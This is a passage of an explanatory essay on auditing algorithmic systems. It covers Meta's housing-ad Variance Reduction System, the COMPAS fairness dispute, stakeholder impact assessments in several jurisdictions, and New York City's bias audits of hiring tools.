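The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose an employer bids $2 for everyone, and the software predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 2% chance that a certain woman will. Ignoring ad quality, the employer's ad is worth 6 cents in his auction and 4 cents in hers. If a rival ad is worth 5 cents in both, he sees the job ad and she sees the rival ad, even though the employer never asked to target men.

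In 2021, Imana and two colleagues tested whether differences in qualifications could explain the gender skew in who saw job advertisements on Facebook. They ran advertisements for two nearly identical delivery jobs, one at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and one at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's job to a more male audience. The same test on LinkedIn found no such skew.

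### The 2022 settlement and the system Meta built

In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta (formerly Facebook) and announced a settlement the same day. ProPublica described the case as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* lists a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under that law but a trivial sum for Meta. The settlement also required Meta to change how it delivers housing advertisements, which was a greater burden.

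Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to meet this obligation. The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently been active. Both sides of the comparison count impressions, or showings, and the gap between them is called the variance:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

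If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible impressions, but 40% of an advertisement's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. The VRS narrows a gap by adjusting bids in the auction. In the job advertisement example, raising the bid by 30% for viewers like the woman would bring it to 5.2 cents in her auction, enough to beat the rival.

In January 2023, Meta and the department agreed on what share of housing advertisements must stay below a variance of 10% and of 5%. The consultancy Guidehouse checks the results every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024, for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

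| Measure | Required share of advertisements | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the first decimal place. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and it used invented data to test Meta's method of calculation. As Imana and colleagues point out, it bought no advertisements, so it had little way to tell whether the totals were right. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta nonetheless presented this first verification, which it had passed, as a step towards fairness and equity in its advertising system.

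Imana and colleagues ran the missing test with 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. They switched the VRS on for one advertisement in each pair by declaring it a housing advertisement. Real housing advertisements have to be declared, so they used advertisements for other products and services, such as hair care, golf, university courses and insurance. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex.

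In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The test is partly circular, because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average audience of the VRS advertisements. But hair-care and golf advertisements would not have reached such similar audiences if the VRS had no effect. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

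The VRS therefore changed Meta's product, but it is less clear that it gave people more opportunities. With the VRS on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost advertisers 12.0% more. For the hair-care advertisement, which would otherwise have gone disproportionately to Black women, both groups being compared saw less of it in four of six pairs. This is called levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

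The settlement's terms count impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement for a flat to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times would count as equal. They also give an advertisement with few impressions as much weight as one with many. Imana and colleagues estimated from a sample of political advertisements that Meta could exempt 79% of all impressions by leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, as one of the race targets allows. They did not find that Meta was doing this, and recommended that the reviewer check. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS deals only with race and sex. The government's complaint had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin.

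Under the Justice Department's 2023 agreement with Meta, court oversight was to run until 27 June 2026. In January 2026, the department's page of compliance updates was still dated 24 January 2025, and the latest review in its case summary covered summer 2024. Meta still requires advertisers to declare housing and job advertisements. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded no substantive change to Meta's help page on these categories between 28 June and 1 August 2026. But that page is about how to declare an advertisement, and Meta could weaken the VRS without changing the page.

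### COMPAS and the dispute over fairness

COMPAS is a set of scores that estimate, among other things, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe sold it to courts and prison services across the United States. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then searched court records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending.

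| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have received a low score. Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied in July 2016 that the last row was the one that mattered. They argued that a judge looking at a medium or high score needs to know how often people with such scores reoffend, and that rate was about the same for both races. They attributed the differences ProPublica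 found to the different reoffending rates in the first row.

Within months, several groups of academics showed that both sides had their sums right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship between the measures in one equation:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with bad scores who reoffend, shown in the table's last row. The false positive and false negative rates are in the second and third rows. If a score had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% for both races, then with Broward County's reoffending rates its false positive rate would be about 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones. An imperfect score cannot equalise all three measures when two groups reoffend at different rates.

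So Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica by fixing a bug. It could have used a different cut-off for each race, but then the same score would have meant different things for defendants of different races, and treating people differently by race raises legal problems. The equation does not show which measure is fairer. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, even if a judge finds another measure more useful. Neither side's measure can correct for bias in who gets charged. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the reoffending rates in the first row are distorted, because they are based on records of charges.

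Northpointe defended its COMPAS score instead of revising it. The clearest change was in how Wisconsin's courts used the score. In July 2016, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider COMPAS but could not let it determine a sentence. It also required sentencing reports that contain a score to carry written warnings, including one that some studies had raised the question of whether such tools overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The court referred to ProPublica's article, although Eric Loomis had brought his challenge before it appeared. The ruling does not show whether the warnings change the sentences judges give.

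Public criticism also led the vendor of COMPAS to disclose information that would presumably have been useful to defendants and their lawyers earlier. In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that a formula using only age and number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, at roughly 65%. They contrasted the formula's two inputs with the 137 questions in the COMPAS questionnaire. The vendor, by then renamed equivant, objected that the risk score used only six inputs and that most of the questions served other purposes.

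### Why the companies responded differently

| | Face analysis | Facebook advertising | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Rival companies named side by side | Years of repeated reporting and experiments | National coverage of one vendor |
| Legal force | None | Lawsuits, then a court-supervised settlement | None on the vendor; a ruling on judges' use of scores |
| Ease of repair | Fairly easy, and overall accuracy rose too | Harder, and advertisers paid more | No repair could equalise every measure |
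| Agreement on the measure | Broad, though Amazon objected | Negotiated with the government | None |
| Main change | New versions with smaller gaps | Fewer targeting options, adjusted delivery | Warnings in Wisconsin |

A comparison within the Facebook case is more useful than one across the three cases, which differ in four ways and so cannot show which difference mattered most. Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements, where the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-care advertisement under each label with three audiences. Those shown it were 43% to 44% Black when it was declared as housing, 55% to 60% when it was declared as a job or credit advertisement, and 60% to 65% with no VRS. The company, technology and advertisement were the same, and the main difference was whether Meta had an enforceable target. This is only one advertisement,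 but I know of no clearer evidence in these cases that legal force changed what a company did.

 

Publicity was enough to get Microsoft and Megvii to fix their products, probably because the fixes also made the products more accurate for customers. Facebook first responded to publicity with a promise, which ProPublica's second test showed it had not kept, and its eventual fix made advertising more expensive. Northpointe could not have known from pressure alone what to fix in COMPAS, because someone first had to choose between the measures of fairness. The Justice Department and Meta did choose a measure, but it counts impressions, so Meta can meet its target without showing housing ads to any more people.

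## Audits of effects on stakeholders, 2018 to 2026

A better measure than Meta's count of impressions could still miss harm, because much of the harm depends on what an organisation does with a system's output. In a stakeholder impact audit, the examiners first list everyone the system affects, including people who never chose to use it. They then find out what could go wrong for each group before deciding what to measure.

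### How an accurate system can harm people

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to look for fraud among 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom are cheating. The model flags 500 people, of whom 120 are cheating and 380 are honest. It classifies 9,540 of the 10,000 correctly, an accuracy of 95.4%. It also passes a common fairness test, because it flags 3.9% of honest claimants with a disability and 3.9% of those without one.

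The effect on the 380 honest people depends on how the agency handles their cases. If an officer checks their papers while payments continue, most will suffer little more than a worrying letter. If the agency freezes their payments for the six weeks it takes them, on average, to clear their names, they go without a combined 2,280 weeks of income. Claimants who need medical records may wait longest, so disabled people can fare worse than others even though the model flags both groups equally often.

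Brown, Davidovic and Hasan make a similar point about lending in *The algorithm audit*, where the harm may come less from bias in a risk score than from how a loan officer uses it. They count anyone an algorithm could affect as a stakeholder, and nearly always society at large. That includes almost everybody, so somebody has to choose whom to consult. Any member of the public can comment under the 2018 proposal from AI Now, a New York research institute. An auditor using the ethical matrix picks the groups and then interviews them. For access to British medical images, the health service would recruit a panel.

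### AI Now's algorithmic impact assessment

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out AI Now's proposal for public agencies, which deploy many systems they did not build. The proposal is modelled on the environmental impact statement, a study that American federal agencies must make before projects such as highways.

The agency first publishes its definition of an automated decision system. The definition should cover software that rates teachers but not the spell-checker on an official's computer, and it should include the people who act on the output. Next, the agency discloses each existing or proposed system, with its purpose, reach and timetable. It then assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will address any problems it finds. Finally, it sets out how outside researchers will get access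 once the system is running, for example within six months.

The public can comment on all of this before the agency signs a contract. People who think the agency hid a system or overlooked a serious concern can complain to an oversight body, or go to court if the agency still refuses to act. The agency repeats the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

The timing of an assessment matters because an agency can most easily reject a system before buying it. But some systems never go through normal purchasing. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed it in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment would have brought scrutiny earlier, and that the city might have rejected the system. The episode shows that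 a deployer can change course after public exposure, though here the exposure came from the press.

The proposal by Reisman and colleagues would affect developers mainly through procurement. It calls for agencies to make vendors waive trade secrecy over tests of performance and bias. Reisman and colleagues expect vendors whose systems are easy to study to win more business, which would push others to follow. This is plausible if many agencies make the same demand, but the proposal includes no trial showing that any vendor changed a product.

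Environmental impact assessment is a mixed precedent. Reisman and colleagues report that impact statements have been credited with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. They also describe a highway plan in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose assessment failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later reached a multi-million-dollar settlement. Reisman and colleagues see public comment as a way to avoid such failures, although environmental assessments already included public participation.

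### The ethical matrix and a worked grid

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded the auditing company ORCAA in 2016. In a 2020 book chapter, she and the philosopher Hanna Gunn described the ethical matrix, a grid with stakeholders in the rows and their concerns in the columns. They adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

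O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, sets out three steps. The auditor first defines the use case, meaning who uses the system, on whom and for which decisions. The auditor then asks each stakeholder group how the system could fail or succeed from that group's point of view. Finally, the auditor takes measurements to find out which of the feared harms are real and which need attention first. ORCAA suggests writing each concern as a sentence that begins "It would be a problem if" and names a specific stakeholder and harm.

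A group whose members have different worries gets more than one row. O'Neil's *Algorithmic Stakeholders* gives the example of older job applicants, who may fear age discrimination that younger applicants don't face. The auditor grades each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. Red marks a grave harm or a breach of a hard limit such as a law, yellow a lesser worry, and green no worry.

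A small grid for the welfare agency might look like this, with the measurement that each cell calls for:

| Stakeholder | An honest person is flagged | Fraud goes undetected | Nobody can explain the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | Red: share flagged, weeks without payment | Green: none needed | Yellow: share who understand the letter |
| Honest claimants with a disability | Red: the same figures for this group alone, time to obtain medical records | Green: none needed | Red: share who get help with an appeal |
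| Claimants' children | Red: missed rent and meals during a freeze | Green: none needed | Green: none needed |
| Fraud investigators | Yellow: hours spent on honest cases | Yellow: fraud found in random checks of unflagged claims | Yellow: share of flags they can explain |
| Agency and taxpayers | Yellow: cost of checks and appeals | Red: money lost, estimated from the same random checks | Red: decisions overturned for lack of reasons |

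The colours here are guesses, and a real auditor would interview people from each row. Still, the grid shows how little of the necessary evidence comes from testing the model. The developer can calculate the share of honest people flagged if it has reliable records of who was honest. Only the agency knows how long it froze payments, and somebody would have to survey families to learn about missed meals. The grid does not yet have a row for people who stop claiming because they fear an accusation. To find them, the agency could compare the number of eligible people who apply before and after it introduces the system.

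Undetected fraud is hard to measure too, because nobody investigates the people the model clears. The agency could check a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged claimants. With 80 cheats among them, it would expect to find about four in the sample. From four cases, it could conclude only that the model had missed between about 20 and 190 cheats.

Once the agency has figures, it faces a trade-off between rows of the grid. Suppose a stricter cut-off flags 250 people, of whom 90 are cheats and 160 are honest. The agency would catch 30 fewer cheats and flag 220 fewer honest people. The grid shows who gains and who loses from that exchange, but not whether the agency should make it. O'Neil accepts that the grading is subjective and that different stakeholders would do it differently. She aims to keep people from overlooking obvious problems.

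*Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how ORCAA helped Colorado implement a 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurance. The law names the characteristics it protects, such as race, religion and disability. The state's insurance division started with life insurance and race, and had to decide which applicants count as similar. Its draft rule let insurers account for the type and size of policy and for the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. If approval rates for otherwise similar applicants still differed by more than five percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer had to investigate further and might have to correct it. The account ends with the draft rule, before any insurer had tested its models under it.

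ORCAA's staff also drew up a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave users diet advice. They gave visitors with eating disorders a separate row because bad advice could cause a relapse. They argue that such an audit could have prevented the failure, but they made this argument in hindsight and imagined the stakeholders' concerns instead of interviewing anyone.

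### Separating performance from relevance

Brown and colleagues published a method in 2021 that splits an audit between two teams, so that an auditor's view of who might suffer does not influence the tests of the algorithm. One team scores the algorithm on 13 metrics, including accuracy, societal bias, explainability and how openly the developer collects data. The other team lists stakeholders' interests and judges how relevant each metric is to each interest, which produces a "relevancy matrix".

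The paper's example is software that grades school essays. Openness about data collection is highly relevant to a pupil's privacy, while bias between social groups has little relevance to privacy but is highly relevant to fair treatment. The audit pairs the two scores for each interest. A result of "low, high" means the algorithm does badly on something that matters greatly to that interest, so a regulator or buyer should look there first.

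The division of labour lets auditors reuse their work. If a school and an employer buy the same system for assessing writing, the accuracy tests may carry over while the relevance judgements change. However, an audit covering five groups of stakeholders with four interests each would need 260 relevance judgements, each with a written justification.

Brown and colleagues call their method a sketch and don't specify how to score most of the metrics. Their example uses fictitious essay software, so it cannot show whether a developer would act on a "low, high" result. The method also falls short of the precise criteria that Lam, Davidovic and colleagues later called for, because two competent teams could reasonably grade the same algorithm differently.

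### Access to NHS images as leverage

Developers of medical AI need large numbers of scans, which Britain's National Health Service (NHS) holds. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed that developers complete an assessment before they could use the NHS's planned national collection of medical images. A data access committee could deny access to a project if the assessment's findings were unsatisfactory, but the developer could still go ahead with other data.

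The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) is the guide for applicants. It describes seven steps:

1. The developer's team meets for two or three hours to work through a template. The team describes best and worst cases, including what happens when the system works as intended but still does harm, and ranks the harms by importance, urgency, difficulty and how easy they are to detect.
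2. The committee screens the applications.
3. A panel of 8 to 12 patients and members of the public, chosen for their varied backgrounds and paid for their time, spends three hours discussing the project.
4. The developer revises the template in light of the discussion.
5. The committee grants or refuses access.
6. The NHS publishes the assessments of successful applicants.
7. The developer revisits the assessment after two years, or earlier if the project changes significantly.

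In the workshop, the developer presents the project in plain English and answers questions. The panel spends 45 to 60 minutes looking for possible harms, while the developer listens and speaks only if the facilitator asks for a technical or factual point. A note-taker appointed by the NHS reports separately to the committee, so the developer cannot leave out awkward comments. The panel does not vote on access.

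The process takes developers relatively little time. The guide estimates 7 to 11 hours in all for the template, workshop and revision. The NHS does more of the work, since it has to recruit, train and pay the panel and write up the results. The publication rule is a weakness because the public would learn least about the projects that caused the most concern. Refused applicants can keep their assessments private, and the committee may publish only anonymised observations about them.

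The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in 2022 that such assessments were largely untested in the public sector, and that most evidence for their usefulness came from other fields. The NHS set up a trial involving a national database of Covid-19 chest images. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a page last edited in February 2026, describes the trial and says that the AI programme behind it has ended, but gives no results. Each applicant in such a trial fills in the template before the workshop and revises it afterwards, so a researcher could compare the two versions to see what the panel changed on paper, but would need a further check to see whether the developer also changed the product.

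### Canada's compulsory questionnaire

Canada was early to make an assessment of this kind compulsory. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had a year to prepare. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people outside the government, such as those on benefits or visas. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes Canada's assessment as checklist-style, and it is much closer to a form than to AI Now's public process.

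An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about steps to reduce it. The risk questions cover topics such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists 13 sections, including one on the reasons for automating, one on consultations and three on reducing risk.

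Each answer earns points. The department adds up the risk points to get a raw impact score. If it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four impact levels:

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Outside review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Software may decide alone |
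| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, short-term | At least one form of expert review | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one form of expert review | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two forms of expert review | A person makes the final decision |

A department's system with a raw score of 55% would be at level III. Enough mitigation points would lower its score to about 47%, or level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the safeguards address the risks that raised the score, but the formula adds up mitigation points regardless of which risks they address, so good answers about privacy could offset an unrelated danger.

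Departments must publish the results. One published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment insurance work, shows how uneven the answers can be. Asked how it would confine the system to its stated purpose, the department first said that it would strictly follow the government's rules for automated decisions and go through the required approval process. This is close to circular, since completing the form is part of following those rules. The department then named a real safeguard, in which staff manually check a random selection of the claims where the model predicts no change in benefit. Those checks can reveal errors that would otherwise stay hidden, like the undetected fraud in the welfare example.

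Outsiders cannot easily tell whether departments have left required assessments undone or the requirement covers few systems. In April 2024, the Canadian Press reported on a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University. The government's website listed only 18 assessments at the time. Many of the tools make no decisions about individuals or predate the requirement, so the gap does not show that departments broke the rule. But the public has to rely on each department's judgement that its system falls outside the directive. AI Now's plan would have required agencies to publish their definition of the systems covered and let people challenge it.

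According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the Treasury Board has repeatedly revised the questions, requirements and scoring. The revisions may have improved the form, but they make scores from different years harder to compare. A better score may reflect a safer system, a changed question or a department that has learned how to answer. The developer is also often a contractor, and the published form records what the department says about the system but not whether the contractor changed it.

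### Audits that Facebook commissioned

Companies can also pay outsiders to study their effects on people, and then decide what to do with the advice. Facebook hired the consultancy BSR to assess the platform's effect on human rights in Myanmar, where people had used it to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. Facebook published the assessment in November 2018 and agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this use of the platform.

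Facebook's civil rights audit was broader. Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, led it from 2018 with lawyers from the firm Relman Colfax. They consulted civil rights groups and examined subjects such as hate speech, voter suppression and the advertising tools that Facebook had agreed to restrict in its 2019 settlement. In their final report in July 2020, the auditors praised some changes but called Facebook's recent decisions to leave up posts by President Trump significant setbacks for civil rights. They had no power to reverse those decisions. On the auditors' recommendation, Facebook did appoint a vice-president for civil rights in January 2021.

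In September 2022, Meta published BSR's review of how it had moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta's responses to the two reviews allow a rough count:

| Meta's response | Civil rights audit, as of November 2021 | Israel and Palestine review, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and commitments | 117 | 21 |
| Carried out, or accepted in full | 65 carried out | 10 accepted |
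| Under way, or accepted in part | 42 | 4 |
| Still under consideration | 8 | 6 |
| Refused | 2 | 1 |

Meta refused very little outright, but its answers were often vague. It put 42 of the 117 civil rights items in a category for work that was in progress or ongoing, which could mean anything from a nearly finished tool to a standing intention. The second column records promises made on the day of publication. Meta did the counting in both cases, and a small change to a help page counts as much as a new detection system.

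The Israel and Palestine review offers better evidence about the product itself. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic posts at a higher rate than Hebrew ones, and that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had launched a Hebrew detector by the time the review came out. The detector directly addresses the gap BSR found, although Meta may have started work on it before BSR raised the problem.

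Even a rough count is impossible for India, because Meta published only a short summary of the assessment it commissioned from the law firm Foley Hoag. The summary appeared in Meta's first annual human rights report, in July 2022. Human rights groups that had contributed to the study objected that they could not see its findings or recommendations. A company that commissions an assessment voluntarily can usually keep it private.

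### Assessment duties in the EU and Colorado

European and American lawmakers have tried to take away some of that discretion. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe who the system will affect, the specific harms they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It must then notify a national regulator of the results.

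The assessment covers similar questions to AI Now's but gives outsiders less of a role. The Act's preamble encourages deployers to involve affected groups where appropriate, but the article doesn't require it. Public bodies generally have to put a summary in an EU database, while a bank doesn't have to publish anything.

Colorado's AI Act, also passed in 2024, covers high-risk systems used in important decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. As passed, it requires most deployers to complete an assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and the state's attorney general can demand to see it. It also requires developers to give deployers the information they need for the assessment, for example in a model card. Model cards have been voluntary, but deployers would now need the information in them and a regulator might ask about it.

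The EU duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Colorado's legislature voted in August 2025 to delay its law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, partly to leave time for amendments. At the start of 2026, both laws could still be revised, and neither had yet required anyone to complete an assessment.

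### Consultation, self-assessment and the measurement of harm

Critics of consultation say that it gives people a hearing but no influence. Facebook's auditors worked for two years and could not stop decisions they thought harmful. Canada's form has a section on consultations, but the people consulted have no veto. To address this problem, AI Now added a court or oversight body that can say no, and the Ada Lovelace Institute added the data committee, which has the same power. This helps only if those bodies are willing to refuse. A hearing may also be useful without a veto, because a developer who learns early that patients will not trust a product has a commercial reason to change it.

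DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* quotes O'Neil as saying, "The matrix shows you who is in power." In the welfare example, the agency has only one of the five rows, but it chooses the cut-off, holds the records and pays the auditor. The matrix makes this imbalance visible but does not correct it.

Critics of self-assessment have a different complaint, that an organisation will judge itself too leniently. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* observes that laws and policies use "audit" for both self-assessments and rigorous independent reviews, so the public may assume that a self-assessment is as rigorous as an independent review. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) likewise call the practical side of the field "muddled and imprecise". Reisman and colleagues themselves worried that agencies would treat the assessment as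 a formality.

Reisman and colleagues want agencies to assess their own systems before outside researchers do, mainly because agencies often don't know what they are running. When students at the University of Maryland asked public bodies in all 50 states about software that predicts reoffending, they sometimes had to explain to the officials what such software was. An outside auditor can do little with an agency that cannot list its own systems. Reisman and colleagues also warn that outside research could become an unfunded burden on academics and communities, and suggest that governments pay for it through an independent oversight body.

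The lack of an agreed measure of harm is harder to fix. Assessors record impacts, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, following researchers at Data & Society, describes as measurable stand-ins for what people experience. Weeks without payment are a fairly good stand-in for hardship. It is much harder to find one for what Reisman and colleagues call representational harm, as when Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. An assessor who counted only lost money or opportunities would have recorded no harm in that case.

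O'Neil replies that no universal checklist is possible, but that people can agree on limits for one system in one use. The Colorado insurance rule partly supports her, since the division settled on a figure of five percentage points. But the division also had to decide which differences between applicants were legitimate, and she regards that as a question of ethics and policy that mathematics can't answer. Limits set case by case also make developers hard to compare. If one agency tracks weeks without payment and another tracks successful appeals, their results don't show which supplier built the less harmful system.

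## The first compulsory audits: hiring software in New York and large platforms in the EU

While lawmakers postponed those assessment duties, two earlier laws already required companies to hire outside auditors. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to some hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest online platforms and search engines since August 2023. Both laws also require companies to publish results, so outsiders can look for signs that the companies changed anything.

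### Which employers need an audit

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and put the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in charge of enforcing it. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The term covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or classify people, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, the law covers early screening as well as final decisions on hiring and promotion, but not searches for people who have yet to apply. It applies only if the job is attached to an office in the city or the employment agency is located there.

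"Substantially" has a narrow meaning. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, but one that gives the same tool's score 40% and a single interview 60% doesn't. In the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules, civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to drop this test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while businesses wanted to keep it (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024, *Auditing Work*). DCWP kept the test in the final rules.

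The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Anyone impartial can do an audit if they don't work for the employer or the vendor, had no part in developing, selling or using the tool, and have no financial interest in either company apart from the audit fee. A vendor can commission an audit for its customers to use, but the legal duty falls on the employer.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city ten business days before it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that the law doesn't define whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so employers can't work out how much they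 would be fined for ignoring it.

### The impact ratio

The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For the hiring tool in the opening example, which passed 30% of men and 20% of women, the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.67. When a tool only scores applicants, without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

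Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 can post the figure and keep using the tool. But other laws still forbid discrimination, and a posted figure below the customary 0.8 could help someone sue.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that men and women are equally likely to get an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so both groups have a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview. The women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.25, but the law doesn't require the auditor to report it. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, since a tool that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1. The required calculations leave out age, disability and religion, and the auditor may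 omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Missing data is a more common problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, who then drop out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all the missing people belonged to one group. If s women out of n were selected and x applicants did not state their sex, the women's true selection rate would lie between these limits:

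s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

With 36 of 180 women selected and 60 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be as low as 36 ÷ 240 = 15%, if all 60 were women who were rejected, or as high as 96 ÷ 240 = 40%, if all 60 were women who were selected. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.33. Of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate such limits, 70% might have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption behind these limits is extreme. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

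The figures may also describe other employers' applicants. An employer can rely on an audit of several companies' pooled records if it contributed some of them or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. Only 16% of the audit reports relied on test data, but the city has set no standards for it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. A ratio near 1 in reports like these is no evidence that the tool treats real applicants equally.

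### A search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. They randomly selected 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, along with leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

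| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The students found the search frustrating, and often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages. When the team emailed the employers to check for anything the students had missed, 26 replied. Two sent audits, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

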